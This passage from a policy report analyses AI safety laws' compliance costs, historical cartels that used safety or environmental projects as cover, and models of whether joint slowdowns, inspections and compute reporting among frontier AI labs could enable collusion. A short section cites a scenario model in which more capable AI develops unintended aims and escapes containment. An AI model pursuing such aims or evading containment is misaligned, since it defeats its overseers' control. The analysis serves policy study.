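The serious duties begin at $500 million in revenue. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how it tests for catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights from theft. It must also review the framework every year, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of any risk assessments of models it uses internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis. In New York, such developers must also file disclosure statements and help pay for the office that supervises them, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50.

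Suppose all this costs $20 million a year, a deliberately high figure for work that is mostly testing and writing. A firm with revenue just over $500 million would spend 4 percent of it on compliance, a much larger share than the biggest labs would spend, as the theory of raising rivals' costs requires. But $20 million is only a seventh of the cost of the $140 million training run and 2 percent of the cost of a billion-dollar one. The expense could matter to a firm that is already short of cash, but it is unlikely to decide whether a company enters the frontier business.

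Official estimates for AI rules are lower still, though they concern a different kind of product. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated compliance costs of €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants. The combined cost is about 5 to 9 percent of the system's price, a larger share than the frontier firm pays in the example above. Critics worried about small companies may therefore have more reason to look at rules on uses of AI than at rules on frontier models.

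SB 53 also contains some support for the moat argument. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law requires much of what they were doing anyway. But it also found that some developers were not reporting enough, so the law requires new work from them.

### What thresholds leave unsolved

Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed compute threshold covers more firms every year. If the price halves every two years, the $140 million run will cost $35 million after four years and less than $9 million after eight. In California and New York, the revenue test would still protect most of these firms from the heavier duties. Small developers are more exposed in the EU, where reaching the threshold would cost about $14 million at today's assumed price and under $1 million in eight years. The European Commission can change the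 EU's threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only make recommendations to the legislature.

Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a computing-power threshold can also miss dangerous models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Developers can also dispute what counts as training, such as whether to include the computing power used to generate artificial training data, and may arrange their work to stay just below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base coverage on something like a company's annual spending on AI research. This would be harder to evade, but it might again cover startups that spend heavily and sell nothing, a problem that New York removed.

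A revenue threshold gives firms a reason to stay small. In the example, a company that goes from $499 million to $501 million in revenue takes on $20 million in compliance costs. If it keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs about $67 million more in sales to recover that cost, so it would earn more at $499 million than at $550 million. In a mature industry, some firms might stay below the threshold. A company that doubles its revenue every year would pass through that range in a little over two months, and it would be foolish to give up that growth to avoid the cost.

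Many small developers adapt a large model rather than train one, and a badly drafted law could treat them as its maker. SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run towards a modified model's total. However, it defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, which appears to spare a startup that fine-tunes a downloaded model. The original RAISE Act also covered "distilled" models, which are small models trained to imitate large ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version leaves them out. In the EU, the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A large lab can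 still pass duties on by contract, for example by requiring business customers to keep records or report incidents.

The exemptions also protect the part of the market that least needs protection. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among models behind the frontier, but thought the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. At the frontier, the rivals most able to hold down the leaders' prices are other firms that can pay for enormous training runs, and the laws cover those firms. For now, the cost of a training run limits their number far more than the law does.

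### Publishing a plan or waiting for permission

An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency. A developer can release a model as soon as it has published the required documents, and no official has to approve it. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further by requiring developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties and similar harms, and letting the attorney general seek damages if they failed. Even that bill would not have created a licensing system, in which a developer needs a regulator's approval to release a model, or perhaps even to train it.

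A licence can exclude a firm that could easily afford the application. Suppose a startup spends $5 million a month and has one finished model that it can't sell until it gets a licence. A three-month review costs it $15 million, and a request for more tests could double that. An established lab also loses money while it waits, but it can keep selling its previous model. The startup's investors must also consider that the regulator might refuse the licence. An open-weight developer could face certain refusal if the licence required it to be able to withdraw the model after release. Incumbents can also argue against each new applicant because licensing decisions involve judgment, whereas a disclosure law involves no applications to oppose.

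Disclosure rules, by contrast, can be too weak. SB 53 lets each large developer write its own framework and punishes it for breaking its promises, so a developer can lower its risk of punishment by promising less. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a regulator with the power to block its release might prevent the harm, but an accurate report published on the day of release would not.

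Lawmakers could reduce the damage to competition by setting fixed deadlines, publishing the tests in advance and exempting small developers. But with that exemption, crossing the threshold would add a much larger burden than it does under SB 53. A growing company could face a ban on its next model instead of a $20 million cost, and its owners might prefer to sell to a lab that already had a licence.

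## When has a safety or public purpose covered collusion before?

Lawmakers usually debate compliance costs in public before imposing them. Agreements between competitors are harder to see, and firms in several industries have made illegal ones while working on projects with a good public purpose.

### Smaller boxes at the same price

A.I.S.E., the European detergent makers' trade association, ran voluntary schemes from the late 1990s to make washing powder more concentrated, so that each wash needed less. The environmental benefit was apparently large, though the figures come from the industry. A.I.S.E.'s *Compaction of Household Laundry Detergents Has Enabled Significant Environmental Savings* (2019) puts the saving at about 30 million tonnes of detergent over two decades.

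The three leading producers, Henkel, Procter & Gamble and Unilever, used one of these schemes to form a cartel, which ran in eight countries from January 2002 to March 2005. According to the European Commission's official summary of the case, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 13 kwietnia 2011 r* (2011, in Polish), they agreed that none of them would use the environmental scheme to gain an advantage over the others and that market shares would stay the same. They also agreed not to lower the price of a box when they made it smaller or lighter, and in some cases they jointly reduced the number of washes it contained. They gave up certain kinds of promotion during the changeover, and in late 2004 they agreed on open price rises, with the market leader in each country going first.

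The scheme suited a cartel because all three firms were changing their packs together, and shoppers could not easily compare the old price per wash with the new one. If a smaller box costs 50 cents less to make and ship, competing firms will eventually pass some of that saving on to customers, but these firms agreed to keep it.

Henkel discovered the cartel in an internal audit, according to Constantine Cannon's *Europeans Engage In A Little Spring Cleaning*, and reported it to the Commission in May 2008, three years after it had ended. Henkel paid no fine because it had reported the cartel. Procter & Gamble paid €211.2 million and Unilever €104 million, after reductions for cooperating. In its press release, which WiredGov reprinted under the title *Antitrust*, the Commission said that the environmental objective "did not require them to coordinate prices".

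The three firms may already have been in the habit of colluding when the environmental project's new packs gave them another occasion. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Laundry detergents cartel* (2011) dates the collusion in France from 1997, five years before the start of the cartel that the Commission punished. The French authority separately fined the three firms and Colgate-Palmolive a total of €367.9 million.

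### Agreeing not to be cleaner than the law requires

The detergent makers delivered the environmental improvement, but in two car cases the authorities accused manufacturers of cooperating to hold such improvements back.

By the late 1960s, car exhaust caused about 60 percent of air pollution in the United States, and the federal government had encouraged carmakers to develop control devices together. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. Time's *Autos* reported that they were accused of cooperating in "hindering and delaying" the devices as far back as 1953. According to the court's opinion, published by vLex as *United States v. Automobile*, the defendants allegedly aimed to end competition in researching, developing, making and installing the equipment, and in buying patents on it from others.

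Carmakers had a motive for such a pact. A pollution-control device makes a car more expensive, and the buyer gets only a tiny share of the cleaner air. But if one company showed that a good device worked, regulators could require every company to fit it. Carmakers could avoid that requirement by agreeing not to move first.

The government never had to prove its case, because the parties settled in October 1969 after eight months of negotiation. They agreed to a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. The companies admitted nothing and paid no fine. The decree barred them from sharing confidential information about emissions technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The court later replaced the decree with its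 *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), again by consent and without testimony or any finding of fact. The "smog conspiracy" is therefore a serious but unproven allegation, although people often cite it as if a court had confirmed it.

The European case is better established because the companies acknowledged what they had done. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held technical meetings about a system for cleaning diesel exhaust. The system sprays a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to help turn harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but the car then needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

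Between June 2009 and October 2014 the companies coordinated the size of these tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills. They also exchanged their assumptions about average AdBlue consumption. Dividing the tank size by the range gives the dose, so a 16-litre tank that has to last 16,000 kilometres allows one litre per 1,000 kilometres. Each company could therefore be confident that no rival was planning to clean exhaust much more thoroughly than the law required. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reports that Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the companies had the technology to do better than the legal standard.

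Daimler revealed the cartel and escaped a fine of about €727 million. Volkswagen had to pay €502.3 million and BMW €372.8 million. Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) notes that the Commission cut all the fines by 20 percent because its theory of harm was new. According to DieselNet, the case was the first in which the EU punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, with no price fixing or division of customers.

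The car cases suggest that cooperation on AI safety could leave the public less safe. Carmakers have this effect when they agree not to exceed the legal minimum, and AI labs could too if they agreed that a certain safeguard was impractical and that none of them would offer it. Critics of the labs seldom mention this danger and usually worry that cooperation will give customers worse or more expensive products.

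### How steel makers packed a vote

Conduit is the tubing that carries electric wires through a building's walls and floors. In 1980 the National Electrical Code, a set of American safety rules written by a private body called the National Fire Protection Association, approved steel conduit but not plastic. Many state and local governments adopt the Code as law, and insurers, inspectors and testing laboratories rely on it, so a product it doesn't approve is very hard to sell.

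A plastics manufacturer, Indian Head, proposed adding its plastic conduit. One of the association's professional panels agreed, and the proposal then needed only a simple majority at the annual meeting. Opponents argued on safety grounds that burning plastic could give off toxic fumes. The steel industry also recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no, at a cost of more than $100,000, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, supplied 155 of them. Lawyers told the U.S. Supreme Court at the hearing that these included the company's own staff, its sales agents and a sales director's wife. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

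Indian Head sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples to $11.4 million. The trial judge threw out the verdict, reasoning that the steel makers had only been trying to influence legislation, as the railroads had in the *Noerr* case. An appeals court restored it, and the Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). The Court reasoned that the private association was not a legislature, even though governments often copied its Code, and that many of its members had a financial interest in keeping competitors out.

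Allied also pointed out that it had obeyed the association's rules. The Court answered that this is not enough if the rules lack safeguards to stop members with a financial interest from biasing the standard. It limited its decision to cases where a party with a financial interest helps set the standard in a private association of market participants, and where the harm comes from the standard's own effect in the market. A steel company that had asked a state legislature to ban plastic conduit would have been safe from antitrust liability.

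The fumes may have been a real hazard, but the outcome of the case did not depend on whether they were. The vote did not depend on it either, because the recruits had come to vote no whatever they heard. A safety standard can therefore exclude a product without anyone properly examining whether it is dangerous.

### A safety defence that the Court would not weigh

The engineers' society in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) openly banned competitive bidding in its code of ethics.

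Their safety argument for the ban was plausible. A client can compare two prices much more easily than the safety of two bridge designs, so price competition might well reward the engineer who spends less time on the calculations. But the Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It reasoned that almost any product can hurt people if made badly, so an exception for dangerous goods and services would leave little of the Sherman Act. The Court also noted that the ban covered even simple projects and expert clients.

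Quinn (1980), in *The United States Supreme Court Decision*, explained to fellow professionals that the ruling did not oblige anyone to bid. An engineer could still refuse to compete on price, but the society could not forbid others from competing that way.

Some antitrust specialists want to keep the law this strict for AI. A member of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel argued that weighing safety against competition is beyond the competition agencies' remit and expertise, and that accepting one such justification would encourage many others. But a court that never weighs the safety argument will sometimes forbid an agreement that would have saved lives. In engineering, the government could limit the resulting danger with building codes and licensing. AI has far fewer such rules, so the same strictness would leave more of the danger uncontrolled.

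### Cooperation that regulators left alone

The investigation of the German carmakers also shows what rivals may do together. On the day of the 2021 decision, the head of the Commission's competition department wrote to the companies about eight other kinds of cooperation on the same exhaust system that he saw no reason to act against. The letter, the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), gives his department's view, not a formal ruling, but it explains how the department distinguished acceptable cooperation from collusion. Five of the eight kinds are especially relevant to AI.

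| What the carmakers did together | Why the department did not object |
|---|---|
| Gave every AdBlue tank the same filler neck | Drivers can use any bottle or pump, and the cleaning does not suffer |
| Wrote minimum quality requirements for parts | Each company can demand more |
| Focused joint development on liquid systems | Each company can still develop and sell other technologies |
| Discussed a network for refilling | They needed one to sell the cars, and shared demand data only in anonymous, combined form |
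| Prepared a common position on future laws | They could use it only to influence legislation, not to coordinate in the market |

The carmakers' engineers worked on legal and illegal subjects in the same programme. A subject's legality depended mostly on whether a company could still do better than the others on something customers or the public cared about. The department also accepted talks about the signal that warns a driver to refill the tank, partly because it saw no evidence that customers choose a car on that basis.

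The letter is more lenient on lobbying than the American smog decree, which barred carmakers from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. But the decree was a remedy for one alleged conspiracy, and American firms can generally lobby together under the *Noerr* decision.

The usual example of successful cooperation on safety is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, inspect each plant, and it circulates the lessons of incidents throughout the industry. The companies had a strong reason to take this seriously, because a bad accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. They also had little competition to suppress, because most sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by state regulators, and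 so did not lose customers by helping one another. AI labs also fear that one company's accident will hurt them all, but they compete for the same customers. INPO is therefore good evidence that companies whose reputations are linked can inspect one another, but weak evidence that direct competitors can do so without colluding.

### Why the cases give no rate

Nobody can estimate from these cases how often cooperation on safety turns into collusion. Competition authorities publish decisions about cartels, but almost nobody documents a technical committee that met for years without breaking competition law, so choosing famous cases makes cooperation look more dangerous than it is. The Commission's letter is unusual in recording lawful cooperation, and it exists only because the same companies were also in a cartel.

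Undetected cartels also create a bias in the other direction. Both European cases depended on a member that confessed to escape a fine. If Henkel's auditors had missed the evidence, textbooks might now present A.I.S.E.'s scheme as a model of voluntary environmental action. The excluded company in the conduit case knew exactly how it had lost and could afford to sue, but a startup that never got as far as proposing a product would have known less and had less money. The cases show that the risk is real and how it works, but any estimate of its probability would be a guess.

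### Warning signs, and how far they apply to AI

The clearest sign of trouble is an agreement that caps what members may achieve. The Commission's officials accepted minimum requirements that any carmaker could exceed, while the Commission punished coordination that discouraged carmakers from exceeding the legal minimum. The same test works well for AI safety measures. It would allow labs to agree on a minimum set of tests, but an agreement to publish no more results than the law requires would raise concern. A joint pause is harder to classify because it limits a model's capability, which may be the source of the danger, whereas the carmakers limited the quality that protected the public. Customers still lose a better product, so a pause deserves scrutiny, but the car cases don't show that it would harm the public overall.

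Secret terms are another sign of collusion. The detergent makers publicized their environmental aims but kept their agreement on prices secret. Open terms are much weaker evidence that an agreement is harmless, since the engineers printed their restriction in a code of ethics. AI labs have good reasons to keep some things secret, such as the exact method by which a model could help someone make a pathogen, but they can disclose which companies have promised what, and for how long, without revealing anything dangerous.

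The conduit case shows the danger of letting interested parties vote on a standard, and AI standards would face almost the same danger. One member of the Chamber's panel thought that a standard-setting organisation could handle AI safety under existing law. Whether it stayed within the law would depend partly on who voted. A broad membership would not be enough. The fire association had more than 31,500 members, including firefighters, academics and officials, but 230 recruits still decided the result. The risk may be greater for AI than it was for electrical wiring, since many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that sell them.

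A rule that covers more than the hazard also deserves suspicion. The engineers' ban covered simple jobs that posed little danger, and the detergent makers did not need to discuss prices in order to shrink a box. An agreement to hold back any AI model that fails a test for help with biological weapons is narrower than an agreement to delay every new model. But the right scope is harder to judge for AI than for washing powder, because one training run improves many abilities at once. A model that gets better at finding software flaws to repair also gets better at finding flaws to attack, so even an honest limit on the second ability may restrict the first. Agreements on prices, customers or market shares are much easier to judge, because no known danger from AI requires them.

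## How could joint limits on capability and release dates weaken competition?

The detergent makers and the German carmakers met and made promises to one another, but firms can sometimes get the same result without meeting. For example, two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road each show their price on a tall sign. Either could win most of the passing trade by charging a few cents less, but the other would match the cut within the hour and both would earn less, so neither cuts. This is called tacit collusion. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) for the European Commission's competition department, explains when it can last.

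To keep holding back together, the firms have to understand what counts as holding back, notice when one of them stops, and respond in a way that leaves the cheat worse off than if it had kept holding back. For AI labs, holding back might mean releasing a major model every twelve months instead of every six, and the punishment might be that the other labs go back to racing. Economists call conduct that makes any of this easier a facilitating practice. Several of the measures that safety advocates propose would qualify, whatever the motive behind them.

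### How patient the firms must be

Suppose n equal firms together earn a profit of 1 in each period in which they all hold back, so each gets 1/n. Let d, the discount factor, be what a dollar due next period is worth to a firm today. A firm that expects to hold back for ever values its profits at

(1/n) × (1 + d + d² + …) = 1 / (n(1 − d))

A firm that breaks ranks takes the whole profit of 1 for one period. Full competition then returns and nobody earns anything extra again. Holding back pays if 1 / (n(1 − d)) is at least 1, which means

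d ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.5 for two firms and 0.75 for four. Extra firms make collusion harder because each has a smaller share to protect and more business to take from its rivals.

If the others notice the cheating only after k periods, the cheat collects the full profit k times, which is worth (1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d). The condition then becomes

dᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n

With four labs and a lag of three periods, d must be at least the cube root of 0.75, or about 0.91.

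| Number of labs | Rivals respond after 1 period | After 3 periods | After 6 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Ordinary companies pass these tests easily. A firm that discounts the future at 10 percent a year has a d of about 0.98 per quarter, and four such firms could keep colluding if they noticed cheating within about three years. The condition can't be enough by itself, or most concentrated industries would be cartels. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that firms that could collude may compete instead, and that theory can't predict which will happen. The condition is more useful for showing which changes in a market make collusion easier.

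### What each safety measure would contribute

A capability ceiling mainly helps firms agree on the terms of collusion. Firms with different products can find it hard to tell what their rivals would regard as aggressive. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether aggressive behavior includes only price cuts or also improvements in quality. A ceiling gives AI firms a clear standard, for example by limiting training runs to a certain number of computing operations. It helps them much less with detecting violations, since outsiders can't see how large a training run is while it is under way.

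An agreed wait between models also sets terms, and it is easier to police because releases are public. If labs have agreed to leave nine months between major models, a launch after five is an obvious breach. Labs could still argue about whether a new version counts as a major model, just as sellers who avoid price cuts might argue about whether a Christmas promotion counts as one.

Advance notice of releases can reduce the gain from breaking a joint limit almost to nothing. A lab that tells its rivals in March about a launch in June gives them three months to prepare a response before it wins any customers. Notice can also help labs settle on terms, because one lab can announce a date, see whether the others move theirs, and then revise it. Both effects depend on rivals learning the date, so a lab can avoid them and still get a safety review by telling only an independent tester that keeps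 the date confidential.

Shared test results help with detection, but how much depends on which results the labs share. A competitor learns little about how well a model will sell from its score on a test of help with biological weapons. It learns much more from a full set of scores for an unreleased model, including coding and office work, because these show how strong a rival product to expect. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, makes a similar distinction. The usual worry, Abbott says, is that shared information reduces firms' uncertainty about one another's strategy, whereas much of what technology firms exchange reduces uncertainty about technical matters.

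Compute reporting would give much earlier warning. A big training run takes months, so a report of the chips in use could reveal a breach before the new model exists. Figures for each lab would reveal breaches far better than an industry total, and recent figures would work better than old ones. Compute also accounts for most of AI companies' spending, according to an Epoch AI analysis that *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites. A detailed compute report would therefore come close to showing a lab's rivals its costs and investment plans.

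Mutual inspection is the strongest aid to detecting labs that break the limits, and it may help a little with punishing them. Ivaldi and colleagues note that partners in a joint venture can punish one another by investing less in it. Similarly, a lab that depended on a shared testing centre or incident database would suffer if the others shut it out. But the labs don't need these forms of punishment, since any of them can respond to a breach by starting to train again.

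Some proposals combine several of these measures. Felstead analyses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and similar models. The other developers are told of the failure and pause work on their similar models too, until the labs have taken adequate precautions. The test sets the terms of coordination, while the notifications provide much of the monitoring needed to detect breaches. Felstead observes that one firm's failed test would hold back another firm's output, even if each had signed a contract only with a common auditor.

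### Verification helps a cartel as much as a safety pact

Labs are unlikely to keep to a pause that nobody can verify. According to Felstead, Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner".

Suppose four labs discount the future at 10 percent a year, and each quarter there is an 8 percent chance that an outside breakthrough wipes out their profits. This risk has the same effect as extra impatience. Multiplying the quarterly discount factor, d, by the 92 percent chance that profits survive the quarter lowers it from 0.976 to 0.898. If the labs take three quarters to discover a breach, the relevant figure is 0.898 cubed, or 0.72, which is below the 0.75 needed, so the arrangement fails. If inspectors find the breach within one quarter, the figure is 0.898 and the arrangement can hold.

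That calculation is the same whatever the labs' reason for holding back. Inspectors who can catch a secret, dangerous training run can also catch a lab secretly building a better product. Inspections that make a safety pact credible would therefore also stabilize a cartel with the same terms.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking labs that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced lab gets ahead of what is safe, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, the labs can't sustain a safe pace. When it is high, they can do so without any agreement, because even a lab whose rival keeps racing would gain by slowing down for a while. At intermediate risk, they can sustain either racing or restraint. One strategy that supports restraint is for both labs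 to keep to the safe pace and, if either breaks away, to race forever, a threat that a cartel could also rely on.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. At some intermediate levels of risk, firms continue to hold back only if the delay is short, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a lasting lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay. Felstead notes that commitments, notifications, verification and penalties may make a pause effective, but would also help a plaintiff prove that competitors had made an agreement and what its terms were.

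Better monitoring can sometimes undermine cooperation, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop, and each would prefer to stop second. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. When firms trust each other only moderately, an improvement in monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, and a further improvement can restore it. Partial verification might therefore be unable to sustain either a safety pact or a cartel.

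A pause may also need more monitoring over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries whose stock of chips keeps expanding, so that a secret breakout takes less time each month. In one illustrative example, both countries gain enough to cover the cost of the necessary monitoring until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about month 32, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. Labs that kept buying chips during a pause would probably also need to inspect one another more closely over time, and would learn more about one another's businesses in the process.

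### Are AI labs well placed to collude?

Ivaldi and colleagues thought collusion over research and development "very unlikely" because firms can't easily see what their rivals' laboratories are doing, and projects have uncertain results that take a long time to arrive. German carmakers later coordinated their exhaust-cleaning systems by meeting and exchanging figures. Their case shows that firms can overcome these obstacles by sharing information, though not that they can collude over research tacitly. Many AI safety proposals recommend that firms share information.

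The simple formula assumes that punishment removes everything the cheat has gained, but a lab that cheats might keep its lead because rivals can't take away its better model. Research on paper mills, which Ivaldi and colleagues cite, found no scope for collusion over capacity when plants never wear out and demand does not grow, because rivals can't undo a firm's expansion. AI models have so far become outdated quickly, with newer ones overtaking them within months. That could change if AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors. A few months' head start might then be permanent, and labs would find any joint slowdown, honest or collusive, hardest to sustain when safety advocates most want one.

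The labs also differ in their incentives to cooperate. A firm with low costs gains more by breaking an agreement and has less to fear from a price war with higher-cost rivals. A lab that must show investors rapid growth before its next funding round will care more about the next two quarters than a division of a rich technology company does. Such a lab could become what economists call a maverick, a firm that refuses any terms the others would accept. The labs would also disagree over the terms, because a ceiling at the level of today's best model lets followers catch up with the leader, while an equal delay for everyone preserves the leader's advantage.

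A pact among the American labs would not include open-weight or Chinese developers. In Gan's illustrative model, a follower six months behind needs about twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, partly because the follower can no longer learn as much from the leader's advances. The labs would lose their technical lead if a collusive slowdown lasted longer than that. Outside competition already exists but is limited. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that open models match closed ones on several valuable tasks at much lower prices, and that some American firms have moved work to Chinese models. But a cartel could exploit the many users who still pay several times the open-model price because switching is costly and closed labs also provide tools, reliable service and accountability.

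Rapid change is probably the best reason to doubt that labs could collude for long. Four firms cannot sustain collusion, however patient they are, if the chance of displacement exceeds 25 percent a period. If cheating takes three periods to detect, that limit falls to about 9 percent. Abbott likewise argues that people overstate antitrust risks in new technologies because they treat today's market positions as fixed. But growth makes collusion easier to sustain, since a firm in an expanding market has more future profit to protect. Growth of 9 percent a quarter would roughly offset an 8 percent quarterly risk of displacement, unless it also attracted new competitors.

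The industry is also prone to collusion because there are few frontier labs and each would like to spend less on training. Suppose four labs each spend $1 billion on a new model every six months, mainly to keep up with the other three. If all four moved to a twelve-month cycle, each would save $1 billion a year without necessarily losing customers to the others. Customers would wait longer for better models, even if the labs never discussed prices.

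In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered, and Amodei said, "I would prefer that." Fudenberg and Koh take these remarks as a sign that each firm would prefer to slow down only if its rivals did. A firm that wanted to collude might make such an offer, but so might one that feared a catastrophe and could not prevent it alone. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that a lawsuit filed in September 2026 relies on later public statements of this kind to allege an illegal agreement.

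Firms that talk to one another can overcome many of these obstacles. The economists Davies and Olczak found that prosecuted cartels had six members on average, often of very unequal size, and contrasted this with the evidence on tacit collusion. The frontier labs are probably too different, and their market too unstable, to sustain a slowdown through tacit collusion alone. An organisation that brought them together to set ceilings, collect reports and send inspectors would remove several of the obstacles that now make collusion unlikely. The danger to competition therefore depends much more on how such an organisation works than on the structure of the market.

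### Limits on a hazard and limits on capability

A joint rule does less damage to competition if it restricts something that customers don't pay for. Suppose labs agree not to release a model that gives real help with making a pathogen. They can still compete on price, speed, coding and everything else that most buyers want, so the agreement brings them little extra profit. A lab that fixes the problem in two weeks can also launch ahead of one that takes two months. If labs instead agree to cap their models' general ability, they remove much of the competition in quality, and a lab gains nothing under the cap by making its model safer sooner.

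A rule that delays only public releases may prevent customers from misusing a model, but the labs can go on training and using stronger systems internally. If the danger is that a lab loses control of its own system, the public would have to wait longer for the model and get little protection from the delay.

For loss of control, however, a narrow limit may not be enough. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that more capable models are more likely to develop unintended aims and are harder to contain. The analysis covers the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering work of AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. With three labs racing, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power that each lab devotes to capability research extends the period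 to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4 percent. Requiring each lab instead to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, five times the assumed normal share, cuts the chance only to about 54 percent.

These results come from a scenario, and the 75 percent is an input that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, the model can't explain why labs would race as fast as it assumes. The common limit maximises the labs' joint payoff, which leaves out consumers' losses from slower progress, as a cartel's calculation would. It also leaves out the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else. An honest regulator who counted both might choose a slower or a faster pace.

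Neither this model nor *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes the money that labs save by training less. In both, the labs hold back only because they fear losing everything. The models therefore show that selfish firms could have a real safety reason to want a joint slowdown, but they can't show how much of an actual slowdown would come from that reason rather than from the wish to save a few billion dollars.

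### What collusion would look like in the data

Four kinds of data would help to distinguish a collusive slowdown from a sincere one.

| | Collusive slowdown | Sincere slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of existing models | Fall more slowly than the cost of running them | Keep falling with that cost |
| Research spending | Total falls and owners keep the savings | More of it goes to safety work |
| Gaps between releases | Lengthen together, even for low-risk models | Lengthen where a model fails a test or is still being tested |
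| Profit margins | Rise and stay high | May also rise |

Prices can help show whether a slowdown is sincere, because a lab that trains less has chips to spare. In Gan's model, computing power withdrawn from capability research goes to serving customers, so a sincere slowdown would increase the supply of existing models and lower their prices. If labs instead left chips idle or cancelled orders for new ones while prices held steady, they would need to explain why. AI prices have been falling so steeply that a cartel might only slow the decline, so analysts should not wait for prices to rise before suspecting one.

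Profit margins are the weakest evidence of the four, because even an honest pause saves money on training and protects every lab from its rivals' next model. How the labs use the extra profit is stronger evidence. A lab that moves researchers and chips to safety work gives up some of the gain, though it could also relabel ordinary product work as safety research. An auditor could check for this by reviewing a sample of the projects.

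The best comparison would be with products that the safety rule doesn't cover. If labs agree to delay only their most powerful models, their small, cheap ones should arrive and fall in price as before. Safety would not easily explain delays or slower price cuts for those models. Developers outside the agreement are a less reliable comparison, because they can raise their prices when the leading labs stop competing hard. Shortages could also mislead, since a scarcity of memory chips might raise every developer's costs and prices without any collusion.

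A burst of price cutting wouldn't prove that the labs were competing. When firms can't see one another's prices, a colluding firm that loses sales can't tell whether a rival has cheated or demand has fallen. The firms may then need occasional price wars to deter cheating, before returning to the high price. Lasting cuts would be better evidence of competition, especially if they tracked the prices of open models. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) suggests watching for price cuts on the leading closed models as a sign that competition from the cheap end of the market has reached them.

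Gaps between model releases will provide little evidence for a long time. A lab that launches two major models a year adds only two observations, and one difficult training run could explain either of them. Prices and computing use change far more often, so they would probably provide the first useful evidence, if someone had recorded them before the slowdown began.

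## Did the labs' 2026 call for a slowdown amount to a cartel?

On the public evidence, the call did not amount to a cartel. Between July and September 2026, the head of one frontier lab proposed that rivals jointly limit the pace of AI, the heads of three others responded warmly, and OpenAI disclosed that it was already working with two competitors. No agreement on a particular limit has come to light, nor has any case of a lab holding back a model because of one. But the labs held their talks in private, and a lawsuit may yet reveal what they discussed.

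### From an open letter to a lawsuit

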